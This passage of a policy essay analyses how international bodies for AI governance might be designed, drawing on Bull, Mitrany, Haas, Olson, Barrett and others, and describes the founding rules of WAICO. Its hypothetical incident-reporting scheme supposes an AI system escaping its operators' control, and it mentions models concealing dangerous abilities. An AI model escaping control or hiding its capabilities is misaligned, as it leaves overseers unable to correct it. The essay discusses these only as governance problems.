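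The League of Nations is Bull's best example, since its sanctions did not save Ethiopia, and Italy soon left. Nuremberg is a weaker one, because later international criminal courts built on it. Wheeler and Dunne argue in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will* that Bull grew increasingly aware that his theory solved only part of the problem he had set himself.

### One agency for each task

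David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, was more interested in what states could do together than in what they could agree not to do. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he rejected plans for a federation and proposed that governments set up a separate agency for each particular need, with the powers its job required. The job would also determine which states belonged, since railways call for cooperation across a continent, shipping links several continents, and aviation needs almost every country. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which managed a river basin across seven U.S. states without merging them.

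Mitrany called this approach functional. It is purposive association with many small purposes, and states do not have to pass a test of values to join. They would give up sovereignty a little at a time, and Mitrany hoped that the habit of solving problems together would gradually make war less likely.

His scheme depends on governments agreeing that a task is technical, which they often can't do when the task affects their relative power. For example, testing an AI model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is engineering work, but it stops being purely technical when the results reveal what a rival's armed forces could do with the model.

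The American political scientist Ernst Haas thought that cooperation between states would spread beyond its original task. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six states had founded by a treaty of 1951, and described a process he called spillover. Governments pool one sector and find that it depends on others they still run separately. For instance, a common market in coal works badly if each member sets railway charges that favour its own mines, so officials and companies press for common rules on freight. Meanwhile, trade unions, firms and political parties notice that a new central body is making decisions they care about. They start to lobby it, and they shift their expectations and eventually their loyalties to it. If Haas was right, a body founded for one narrow purpose could produce something like a community without anyone having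 designed it.

The early record was encouraging, with the same six states agreeing in 1957 to found a general common market and an atomic energy community. But France's parliament had already blocked a planned defence community in 1954, and in 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Council's meetings for about six months, partly to resist majority voting. Stanley Hoffmann, another political scientist, concluded in 1966 that governments would pool authority over economic matters much more readily than over foreign policy and defence. By 1975 Haas himself was writing about the obsolescence of regional integration theory.

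European integration later sped up again, with a single market and then a common currency, so spillover does sometimes happen. But governments negotiated each of those steps and could have refused. In many other cases, cooperation has not spread beyond its original purpose. Since 1874, the Universal Postal Union has set the terms on which hostile states exchange letters, without drawing them into a political union.

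In *Europäisches Gemeinschaftsrecht* (1972), the German lawyer Hans Peter Ipsen called the European Communities a purpose-bound association (*Zweckverband*) of functional integration. In German local government, a *Zweckverband* is a body that several municipalities create to run a service such as a waterworks. It has powers over the water supply, but the municipalities remain separate and nobody expects their residents to feel loyal to it. Ipsen thought that the Communities similarly owed their authority to the tasks in their treaties and were not a state in the making.

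His description fits the European Union less well. The Union has its own citizenship, most of its members use its currency, and its treaty lists its founding values. Founders who want a body to keep to its original purpose should therefore make that purpose hard to amend, because describing the body as purpose-bound won't stop its purpose from changing. Founders who instead hope the body will grow can't rely on spillover.

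### When states do form a community

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues looked for groups of people who had stopped expecting war with each other, which they called security communities. Members of such a group share a sense of community, and their institutions and practices are strong enough that they can dependably expect to settle their disputes peacefully for a long time.

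Some security communities have a single government. Deutsch called these amalgamated and gave the United States as an example. In others, called pluralistic, the states remain separate, as the United States and Canada do. Norway and Sweden moved from the first kind to the second when they ended their union in 1905 without a war.

The team found three conditions for a pluralistic security community:

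- the members' main political values are compatible
- each government can respond to the others' needs and messages quickly and without violence
- each can predict how the others will behave

Amalgamation required much more, including close economic ties and movement of people, and the team judged it harder to achieve and preserve.

Compatible values need not be identical. Religious differences, for example, matter much less once people stop fighting over them in politics. The other two conditions describe conduct, and states can only show over years that they meet them. This supports the earlier suspicion that professing values in a charter does not create the kind of bond Tönnies had in mind, but it also shows that states can acquire something close to it.

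It is uncertain how far the findings extend, because the historical cases came from Europe and North America and it is hard to tell whether compatible values produced peace or resulted from a long period of it.

### A promise to report dangerous AI incidents

Suppose two rival states with frontier AI companies, together with several smaller states, promise to tell each other within three days when an AI system in their territory escapes its operators' control or causes serious harm abroad. The example is invented, although the United States and China have announced an incident channel. Each theory explains differently why members would keep the promise.

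| Position | What holds the agreement together | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Purposive association | A shared aim of preventing accidents | A member decides that secrecy serves it better |
| Practical association (Nardin) | Recognition that the rule binds everyone, whatever their aims | Members break the rule and no longer bother with excuses |
| Pluralist society (Bull) | A common interest in coexistence and in keeping promises | The body takes on more enforcement than its members will support |
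| Solidarist society | A collective will to prevent harm and enforce the rule | A powerful member breaks the rule and nobody acts |
| Functional agency (Mitrany) | The usefulness of a technical service | Members start to use the reports as military intelligence |
| Spillover (Haas) | Companies and officials who have come to rely on the agency | Governments block the related measures it needs |
| *Zweckverband* (Ipsen) | The tasks and powers in the founding treaty | A new kind of incident falls outside the task |
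| Security community (Deutsch) | Experience of prompt replies and predictable conduct | A crisis makes one side unresponsive or unpredictable |

Suppose a company in one of the rival states loses control of an AI system for a weekend, and nobody abroad notices. Reporting the incident would embarrass the government and might reveal what the system can do.

Nardin's theory explains why the government ought to report, but it gives little reason to expect that the government will. The evidence from diplomatic immunity doesn't help much, because a state that arrests an ambassador does so in public and has to explain itself, while a government that hides an incident does not. Deutsch's conditions would help, since a government that trusted the other side to respond sensibly would have less to fear from reporting. But rivals are unlikely to meet those conditions at the start, and spillover takes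 years, if it happens at all.

A solidarist might add a penalty for failing to report. The penalty would deter concealment only if other governments had some chance of discovering it, and it would give a government that had missed the deadline a reason never to report. Bull's warning about overburdened institutions seems right here.

Mitrany's approach is more promising because it can reduce what a state gives up by reporting an incident. A technical agency could ask only for what other operators need to protect themselves, such as how the system escaped, and not what else it can do. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments agreed within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, is a precedent. It requires a state to report accidents whose radiation could affect other countries. The analogy is imperfect because Swedish instruments detected the fallout from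 Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, whereas an escaped AI system may leave no trace that a neighbouring country can measure.

A narrow agency would still fail if the two rivals came to see AI as a contest for survival. They would then behave as Oakeshott said states do in war, and each would see reporting an incident as helping the enemy. If the rivalry stayed short of that, the founders could word the duty to report incidents as a rule of conduct that applies whatever a member's aims are, and give the reports to a technical agency with no power to punish. They could also require members to report minor incidents and answer questions about them by a deadline. Each government would then have a record of how promptly the other replies before deciding whether to report a serious incident.

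## How the number of members affects cooperation

Each government that joins an international body brings money, staff or information, but it also gives the other members one more government to leave the work to. Economists have studied which effect is larger, and their answers depend mostly on what the members produce together and whether they can keep outsiders from benefiting from it.

### Why small groups find it easier to pay

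In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson called a benefit a collective good if a group cannot feasibly withhold it from any member once one member has paid for it. A published method for testing whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon is a collective good for governments, since all of them can read it, whoever paid for the research.

A member will pay the full cost alone if its own gain exceeds that cost. In Olson's notation this requires F > C/V, where V is the gain to the group, F is the member's share of that gain and C is the cost. Suppose the testing method costs $40 million to develop and is worth $100 million to all governments together, so that C/V is 0.4. A state that gets half the benefit gains $50 million and would pay the full $40 million. If ten states share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million and none would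 pay alone, although together they would have a net gain of $60 million.

The ten could still agree to pay $4 million each. If one stopped paying, the other nine would notice their bills rise and might stop too. The first state may foresee this and keep paying, or it may gamble that the others will not stop. Olson thought theory could not predict what groups of this size would do. In a very large group, nobody notices one missing payment. Olson was certain that such a group would go without the good unless someone compelled members to contribute or offered them something extra for doing so.

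Organising also costs more as a group grows, because more members have to find each other and bargain over who pays what.

Small groups also spend too little. The state that gets half the benefit stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still bring the group nearly two. States with smaller shares already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and suggested it could explain why large countries seem to pay a disproportionate part of the costs of the UN and NATO. The largest member can threaten to cut its spending unless the others pay more, but the threat isn't very believable because that member would suffer most if it followed through.

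Inequality among members can help cooperation because it makes it more likely that somebody pays. A government with a large AI industry and many computer systems to protect has a bigger stake in good tests than most others, so it may fund them regardless of what the other members do.

Olson also considered whether loyalty or ideology could replace these incentives. He used the example of the national state, which can draw on patriotism, often a common religion or language, and the usefulness of law and order. He noted that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, and that all of them tax. This weakens the case for relying on shared commitments to fund an international body, although the comparison is not exact, because contributions from ten members are much easier to notice than those from ten million taxpayers. Olson accepted that a group can make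 contributions more noticeable by publicising them. An AI body could publish what each member paid and which tests it ran.

### When members want to keep others out

Whether a group wants more members depends on the kind of benefit it seeks. A lobbying organisation wants as many members as it can get, because newcomers share the costs and one member's benefit does not reduce another's. Firms in a market want fewer rivals, because if one sells more at the going price, the others must sell less. Olson called the lobby's benefit inclusive and the firms' benefit exclusive.

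Exclusive groups are also vulnerable to holdouts. If firms agree to restrict output to keep the price up, a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take most of the gain. The agreement therefore usually works only if every firm joins, so each can demand a larger share in return for joining. Olson noted that an agreement can survive a lone holdout if the holdout's costs rise so steeply that it cannot expand much.

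Between these cases are goods that several people can share until they start to get in each other's way. Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. An extra member reduces what everyone else has to pay and makes the pool more crowded. The club has reached its best size when these two effects are equal. Buchanan writes the condition as

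u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r

The left side is the effect of one more member on a person's enjoyment, measured in money, and the right side is the effect on that person's costs. Both are normally negative.

In an invented example, several states share a secure computing cluster and split its $100 million annual cost equally. Each additional member makes everyone wait longer for computing time, a delay each member would pay $1 million a year to avoid. Going from nine members to ten saves each existing member about $1.11 million a year, which is more than enough to make up for the delay. Going from ten to eleven saves each only about $0.91 million, so the best size is ten. If each new member also increases the risk that secrets leak, and each existing member would pay $4 million a year to avoid the added delay and risk, the best size falls to five. With only the original delay, the best size for a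 cluster that costs four times as much to run would be twenty. Buchanan therefore has the members choose the size of the facility and the number of members together.

A published testing method does not become crowded as more members use it, so Buchanan's condition implies that any club that leaves someone out is too small. His theory also assumes that people join for what they get out of the facility. A footnote excludes clubs that people join for camaraderie, so the theory is of little use for understanding governments that join a body to be seen with friendly governments.

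### Barrett's self-enforcing agreement

Neither Olson nor Buchanan worked out how many states would keep to a treaty that nobody can enforce. The economist Scott Barrett did, with pollution and fisheries in mind. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, imagines N identical states that each choose a level of effort q. Every state benefits from the total effort Q, whoever makes it, and pays for its own. Its net benefit is

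bQ − cq²/2

An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The argument runs as follows.

1. A state outside the agreement considers only itself. Another unit of effort brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c.
2. The k members consider each other as well. Another unit of effort brings them kb between them, so each provides kb/c.
3. If one member leaves, it cuts its own effort from kb/c to b/c. The other k − 1 members now have one state fewer to consider, so each of them cuts its effort by b/c. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1)b/c. In units of b²/c, the leaver loses a benefit of 2(k − 1).
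4. The leaver also saves money. Its costs fall by (k² − 1)/2 in the same units.
5. Its gain from leaving is therefore (k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1), which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A member's gain from leaving the coalition is negative when there are two members, zero when there are three and positive when there are more, so no coalition of more than three is stable. The total number of states, N, drops out of the calculation, so this limit is the same whether the world has ten states or two hundred.

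Barrett gives figures for ten states, with b = 10 and c = 0.25, so that one unit of b²/c is 400.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Gain from leaving | Total for all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | −200 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 0 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 1,600 | 94,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | (none outside) | 12,600 | 200,000 |

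With no agreement, the ten states get 38,000 in total. The stable agreement of three therefore achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

The smallest penalty that would keep a member from leaving equals what it would gain by leaving. With five members, that gain is 4 units, or 23 percent of what each gets from belonging. With ten, it is 31.5 units, or 63 percent. To hold its members to a burdensome promise, a body of ten states thus needs a penalty nearly eight times as large as a body of five does, and it would have to impose that penalty on a sovereign government.

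In Barrett's model, if a fourth state joined the three members, each member's payoff would rise from 4,600 to 5,600. The members would therefore welcome other states, but none would join. In Buchanan's club, the ten members would refuse an eleventh. People who argue for "small" bodies often conflate these two cases, although only Buchanan's gives founders a reason to restrict entry.

The model treats all the states as identical, so it doesn't explain which three would sign when each would rather stay outside. The number three also depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. Barrett's report lists other shapes for which anywhere from none to all of the states would sign.

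*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains much of this variation with a model in which a state either cooperates or doesn't. Suppose that a state loses 10 by cooperating, and that its cooperation gives every state, including itself, 4. Two cooperating states would each lose 2 overall, while three would each gain 2. If one of the three leaves, the other two do better to stop cooperating as well, so the leaver loses its gain and has a reason to stay. With four members, each gains 6. If one leaves, the other three still gain 2 each by continuing, and the leaver gets 12 without cooperating, so each of the four has a reason to leave.

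In this model, all of the world's 200 or so states will cooperate only if the other 199 would find it not worth continuing when one leaves. Each state's gain from full cooperation therefore can't exceed the amount that one state's effort adds to that gain. Barrett concludes that a global treaty can be self-enforcing only when its total gains are small.

Barrett answers two possible objections. The first is that states deal with each other repeatedly, and game theorists can show that any number of patient players could cooperate by threatening to punish defectors for long enough. Barrett replies that the punishment also hurts the states that carry it out. When more states take part, they lose more in total and are more tempted to meet and forgive the defector. The second objection is that governments mostly keep the treaties they sign. Barrett accepts this for the sake of argument but finds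 that it makes little or no difference, because the rule that treaties are binding doesn't oblige any state to sign one. The rules of conduct that Nardin described therefore can't solve free riding by themselves.

### Three conjectures about membership

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal distinguish who may join an institution, which its founders choose, from how many states the problem involves, which they don't. They offer three conjectures about how the problem should affect the founders' choice, assuming that states design institutions deliberately and for self-interested reasons.

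One conjecture is that founders will restrict membership more as enforcement gets harder. It draws on arguments from Olson and Buchanan that cheating is harder to prevent in large groups, and that a body that reserves its benefits for members gives states a reason to meet its conditions for admission. It also draws on George Downs and David Rocke's point that when one of three states breaks an agreement, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. An unreliable member can therefore do more harm inside the agreement than outside it. The conjecture predicts wide membership where nobody gains by cheating, as with most technical standards.

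Their second conjecture is that founders restrict membership more when they are unsure what other states want. An entry test helps members judge an applicant's intentions if it is demanding enough to deter a state that plans to cheat but not a cooperative one. The World Trade Organization makes applicants change their domestic economic rules before they join, and NATO requires political and military reforms.

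The third conjecture points the other way, with membership widening as states quarrel more over who gets what. In a pair, one state's relative gain is the other's relative loss. With more members, each has less reason to measure itself against any particular one, and a state that does badly against one partner may do well against another. (Adding issues to the bargain can have a similar effect.)

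Eight case studies by other scholars tested these and other conjectures. The three editors' concluding article, *Rational Design* (2001), reported strong support for the second and third conjectures in two studies each. All three studies that addressed the enforcement conjecture contradicted it, two of them with qualifications.

Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, who studied environmental agreements, found that restricting membership doesn't help when some states cause the harm and others suffer it. The editors give the example of German industry dumping chemicals into the Ruhr, which harms the Dutch downstream. An agreement that excludes Germany does nothing for the Dutch. The editors also noted that international bodies rarely expel anyone, so the threat of exclusion is weak.

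The studies supported the other two conjectures, but with some changes to the reasoning. Andrew Kydd's study of alliances found that entry criteria help members choose reliable partners but also affect trust between the alliance and outsiders. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war found that wide membership settled disputes by showing that states accepted one set of rules, rather than by giving them more to trade. The evidence is thin, with only two or three studies per conjecture, each on a different subject. Still, the failure of the enforcement conjecture fits Barrett's table, in which every member gains when an outsider joins.

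### When the least careful member sets everyone's safety

So far, contributions have added up, and one state's laziness has left a gap that another could fill. Some goods don't work like that. A sea wall protects the town behind it only to the height of its lowest stretch, and neighbours who build theirs higher gain nothing. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule. If x_i is what member i contributes, everyone gets

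X = min x_i

He contrasted it with the best-shot rule, under which the largest single contribution counts and the rest are wasted.

Suppose that two states, A and B, each have a company that could lose control of a dangerous AI system, and that such an accident would harm both states. Being careful lowers a state's payoff by 2. If both are careful, each gets safety worth 5. If either is careless, neither gets it. The table lists A's payoff first.

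| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| A is careless | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A does better to be careful too, since 3 is more than 0. If B is careless, A would lose 2 by taking precautions and achieve nothing, so A does better to be careless. It is therefore stable for both states to be careful or for both to be careless, although both are better off when they are careful. Neither has a reason to free ride, because a careless state gains nothing from the other's precautions.

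A should be careful if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is above 40 percent, the point at which 5 times the probability equals the 2 units A gives up by being careful. With ten such states, A needs all nine others to be careful. If A thinks they are equally reliable and act independently, the probability that each will be careful must be above about 90 percent. A large group can therefore fail at a weakest-link task even when every member would gladly do its part, because no member is sure enough that all the others will do theirs.

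Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the idea on people in a laboratory. As they had predicted, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. But their players took turns, which makes trust easier than it is between two governments acting in secret. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed the harder case in which each player knows only its own costs. They again found several stable outcomes, and even the best was inefficient.

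Institutions can help states cooperate. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies a milder version of the problem, in which the lowest contribution counts most but the others also count. It shows that states can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave all of them better off than if they acted separately. For the two states in the example, the arrangement might only be a way for each to check the other's precautions before paying for its own.

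The result in this example changes if a state can gain enough by being careless. Suppose a state that cuts corners while the other is careful gains a technological lead worth 4. Because being careful yields only 3, each state would then rather cut corners when the other is careful, and mutual care is no longer stable. It would still be stable if the lead were worth 2. Whether two rivals are in a weakest-link situation or something more like a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much they think they would gain by racing ahead, and governments may well misjudge this.

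### Which model fits which task in AI

Methods for testing AI models come closest to Olson's inclusive good. One government can use a test without making it less useful to others, and a few governments with large stakes have reason to pay for developing it. Extra members do no harm as users, though they may slow the drafting. A small group could therefore write the methods and let everyone adopt them. The larger members would pay more than their share, and they should probably expect this. However, if a test's details would help someone evade it, publishing them could do harm, and the test becomes more like Buchanan's club good.

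Shared computing power and confidential test results are club goods, because members can exclude outsiders and each new member lengthens the wait for computing time or raises the risk of a leak. The seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative plan to pool computing capacity, so they have a sound economic reason to limit membership, apart from any values they share.

Research into defences may follow the best-shot rule. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is concealing dangerous abilities, nobody needs the second-best method. Free riding is worst in such cases, but Olson's point about unequal groups partly offsets it, because a state with enough at stake would pay for the research alone. A consortium would help mainly if the research cost more than any single member would spend, or if several teams trying different methods were more likely to succeed than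 one.

A joint limit on training more powerful systems is harder to classify, but Olson's exclusive group is a better guide to it than Barrett's model. Barrett's model fits in one respect, since restraint burdens the state that exercises it and benefits everyone. But the model assumes that states are interchangeable and care only about their own payoffs, whereas the governments of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, care a great deal about who is ahead. A lead is fixed in supply, as sales are in a market, so the leading states are rivals, as in Olson's exclusive group, even though each needs the other's consent to a limit. An agreement among three countries without frontier companies could meet Barrett's condition for stability without affecting what the leaders build.

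A limit requires every capable state to take part, so each can hold out for better terms. Olson's exception would apply if a holdout lacked the chips or electricity to expand quickly, because the others could then tolerate its absence for a while.

In Barrett's models, cooperation lasts only if the remaining members would really cut back their own cooperation after one defects. Governments wouldn't stop guarding their own models against theft because another had grown careless, so threatening to do so would be pointless. Under an agreement to pause training, rivalry makes the threat to resume believable, because a government that saw its rival racing ahead would want to resume anyway. Detection is the weak point, since the threat would come too late if either side could train in secret for a year, and a false alarm could end the agreement as surely as a real breach.

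Koremenos and colleagues' third conjecture is a reason to bring in more states, since disputes over relative gains are worst between two. For frontier AI, adding members probably helps only if they have something the two leading states want, such as chips or the machines that make them. Otherwise, even with twenty new members, the two leaders would keep comparing themselves with each other.

Preventing theft of dangerous models, or loss of control over them, is closer to a weakest-link task, at least while the rewards for rushing stay modest. Safety then depends mostly on the least careful actor, so it helps that few developers can build such models. If one of them published a dangerous model's weights, the number of actors whose care matters would grow quickly to include everyone with a copy.

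### The capable and the like-minded

In Olson's and Barrett's work, a "small" group is one in which few actors can affect the result. Diplomats often use the word to mean a few governments that get on well. Koremenos and colleagues treat the number of actors separately from membership. The distinction matters because ten allies can found a body with few members without changing the number of states that affect the problem.

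In a weakest-link task, one capable state's absence can cancel the benefit of cooperation among the others. If nine allied states protect their most dangerous models to a level of 8 on some scale, and a capable state outside the group stays at 2, the world's protection is 2, even if the allies spend heavily to reach 10. If the task is instead to run a shared laboratory, the allies lose little from that state's absence except the money it would have contributed.

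Like-minded governments that know each other's intentions can share secrets at lower risk, and they may find it easier to agree on who pays. These advantages matter most in clubs. A limit on training or a common standard of care has to include those able to develop frontier AI, even if they dislike each other. The bilateral dialogue between the United States and China is a small group of this kind, but the signatories of the Paris Declaration are not, because neither government signed it. Some developers did sign, and their signatures may matter more than some of the governments' if the limit or standard depends on companies rather than states.

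When capable rivals begin with little knowledge of each other's intentions, Koremenos and colleagues expect founders to set a demanding entry test. Founders could test practices rather than values, for example by asking each state to let foreign inspectors see how its companies secure their models. A government that planned to cheat would find this much harder to accept than signing a statement of principles.

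## Who may join: shared values, capability or statehood

Founders can judge applicants by their values, by their capabilities, or only by whether they are states. A values test admits governments that profess certain principles, usually human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A capability test admits governments that can do something relevant to the body's work, such as supplying advanced chips, running demanding safety tests or regulating a company that trains frontier models. A statehood test admits any state that accepts the founding agreement. Founders can also combine tests, as the European Union does in requiring applicants to be European and democratic.

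### What each test is good for

The case for a values test is mostly practical. Its supporters expect governments with similar values to keep their promises to each other and to be safer partners for sharing secrets. A plausible reason for the first expectation is that a government that answers to courts, an opposition and a free press finds it hard to break a promise quietly, because a dismissed engineer can go to a newspaper. Secrecy matters because a detailed test report may show how to get past a model's safeguards, and a government would rather share it with a partner it never expects to fight.

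The first argument depends on domestic institutions and the second on friendly relations, rather than on the values governments profess. A state can have either without the other. A values test also assesses a government only when it joins, and the next election may bring in people with different values.

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) argues that states can cooperate in specific domains without first agreeing on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, which are better evidence of what organisations hope for than of what governments will do. But the claim fits the history of the postal union and the rules on envoys.

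A capability test brings in the governments that are essential to a limit on training, because their companies could cause the harm. But founders would have to choose a measure, such as the computing power in a country or the scores of its best models, and any list based on it would soon be out of date. Companies also own most of the capability, so a government might qualify without having much control over the systems that qualified it. And if a seat is valuable, a state may build a frontier model to get one, which a body concerned with loss of control should be especially careful not to encourage.

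Opening membership to any state follows the principle of sovereign equality in the UN Charter. Founders do not have to judge applicants' politics or AI capabilities, and outsiders cannot easily dismiss the resulting rules as the work of a small group. But the founders have to accept members with little to contribute, and perhaps a few that want the body to fail.

### Fifteen bodies compared

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, draft, June 2026) compares how fifteen AI governance bodies and texts admit members and what they emphasise. It covers prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of developing countries, and Chinese initiatives.

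They classified each entry rule as values-gated, capability-gated, regional or open to all, and placed the breadth of membership on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, and combined five of these scores into one index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Two further scores measure how strongly a text emphasises closing the global divide in AI (0 to 2) and how much of an organisation exists (0 to 5). The second score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows ten of the fifteen cases.

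| Body or text | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
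| Global Partnership on AI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the standard example of a values test. A group of mostly advanced economies launched it in 2020 to promote AI consistent with human rights and their shared democratic values, and it partnered with the OECD in 2024. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has a similar test in its preamble, which refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values.

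Guey and colleagues code every body that requires shared values as leaning towards rights and safety, and every body open to all as either at zero on this scale or leaning towards sovereignty and development. They conclude that WAICO was designed for a position no established body holds: it is open to any state, has no values test and puts development first. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration without an organisation, shares that position.

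The pattern is probably real, but the study exaggerates how empty WAICO's position was. The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3. A text that stressed all five principles equally and fully would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1, half a point below the Chinese initiative. The position counts as empty only if its boundary falls between those two scores, and a single half-point judgement could change either score. Openness is also one of the positive terms, which may partly explain why open bodies score high.

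Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the cases by their own judgement, have not tested whether other coders would agree, and covered only fifteen of more than a hundred bodies in the field. They chose cases to represent four groups, so some clustering was to be expected. They also coded WAICO from its founders' stated intentions, before it had a founding agreement, and it would score higher on organisation today.

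Only the OECD principles count as capability-gated, and the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, few of which have a frontier developer. So none of the fifteen cases uses a capability test in the sense that matters for frontier AI. The cases provide plenty of evidence on values tests and open membership but very little on capability tests, which the economic argument in the previous section would support for limits on training.

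### How WAICO was founded

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) quotes the government as welcoming "all countries that are sincere and willing" to join the preparatory work. No country formally announced its membership for most of the following year. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that Serbia's government decided to become a founding member on 25 June 2026, citing scientific cooperation, shared knowledge and joint research projects.

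Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists senior officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

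China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify it and put the number of founding members at 38. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. It reportedly did so on 26 November, the day Russia approved it, which would mean that at least one other state had ratified by then.

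### The rules in the founding agreement

In an article-by-article review of the agreement, the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) reports that Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. But the Council, where members take decisions, must approve each application. Members may leave on a year's notice. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the Council can make any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation an observer.

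WAICO has four purposes under Article 2: making human-centred AI available to all, building an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrowing the divide in access, and addressing risks together. Its functions include matching states that need AI with states that can supply it, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Military AI is outside its scope. These purposes and functions range from training courses to global risk, so members can decide later what WAICO is mainly for. The Foreign Ministry spokesman has since emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

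The Council first tries to decide by consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. A meeting is valid only if two-thirds of all members are present.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass a proposal at a bare quorum | Votes to pass a proposal with everyone present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
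| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras puts the number of votes needed among 29 members at 13, but 13 out of 20 is just short of two-thirds. He also warns that with only three members, one vote could carry a decision, though this would require a second member to attend and abstain, assuming that abstentions do not count as votes. His broader worry is reasonable, since a body that starts work with three members may take early decisions that the other signatories have to accept.

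Each member's annual contribution depends on its class in the Universal Postal Union's system, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider what a member can afford. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes.

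China has no veto under these rules, and most of its influence will probably come from other sources. It provides the headquarters and is the only one of the known signatories with several leading developers of frontier AI. President Xi also announced that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects as well as training programmes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. The pledge does not tie the money to WAICO membership, but a government that hopes for some of it will hesitate to outvote China. Olson expected the member with the largest stake to pay more than its share, and China might gain influence by doing so.

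### Open rules, lopsided membership

SESEC names 37 of the signatories: 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and India is not among them. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population, although the share is closer to two-fifths by recent population figures.

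Guey and colleagues had made three predictions by which to judge their account, and all three have held up so far.

1. *Members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies.* Most of the 37 are.
2. *The founding agreement would impose no political condition on entry.* Article 10 has none, although the Council could apply one informally when it considers applications.
3. *WAICO would have few members in common with GPAI.* Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined GPAI by the time of its merger with the OECD, which makes three.

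The overlaps with other values-gated bodies are also small. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement two years later, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows. These governments evidently see no need to choose between the two camps.

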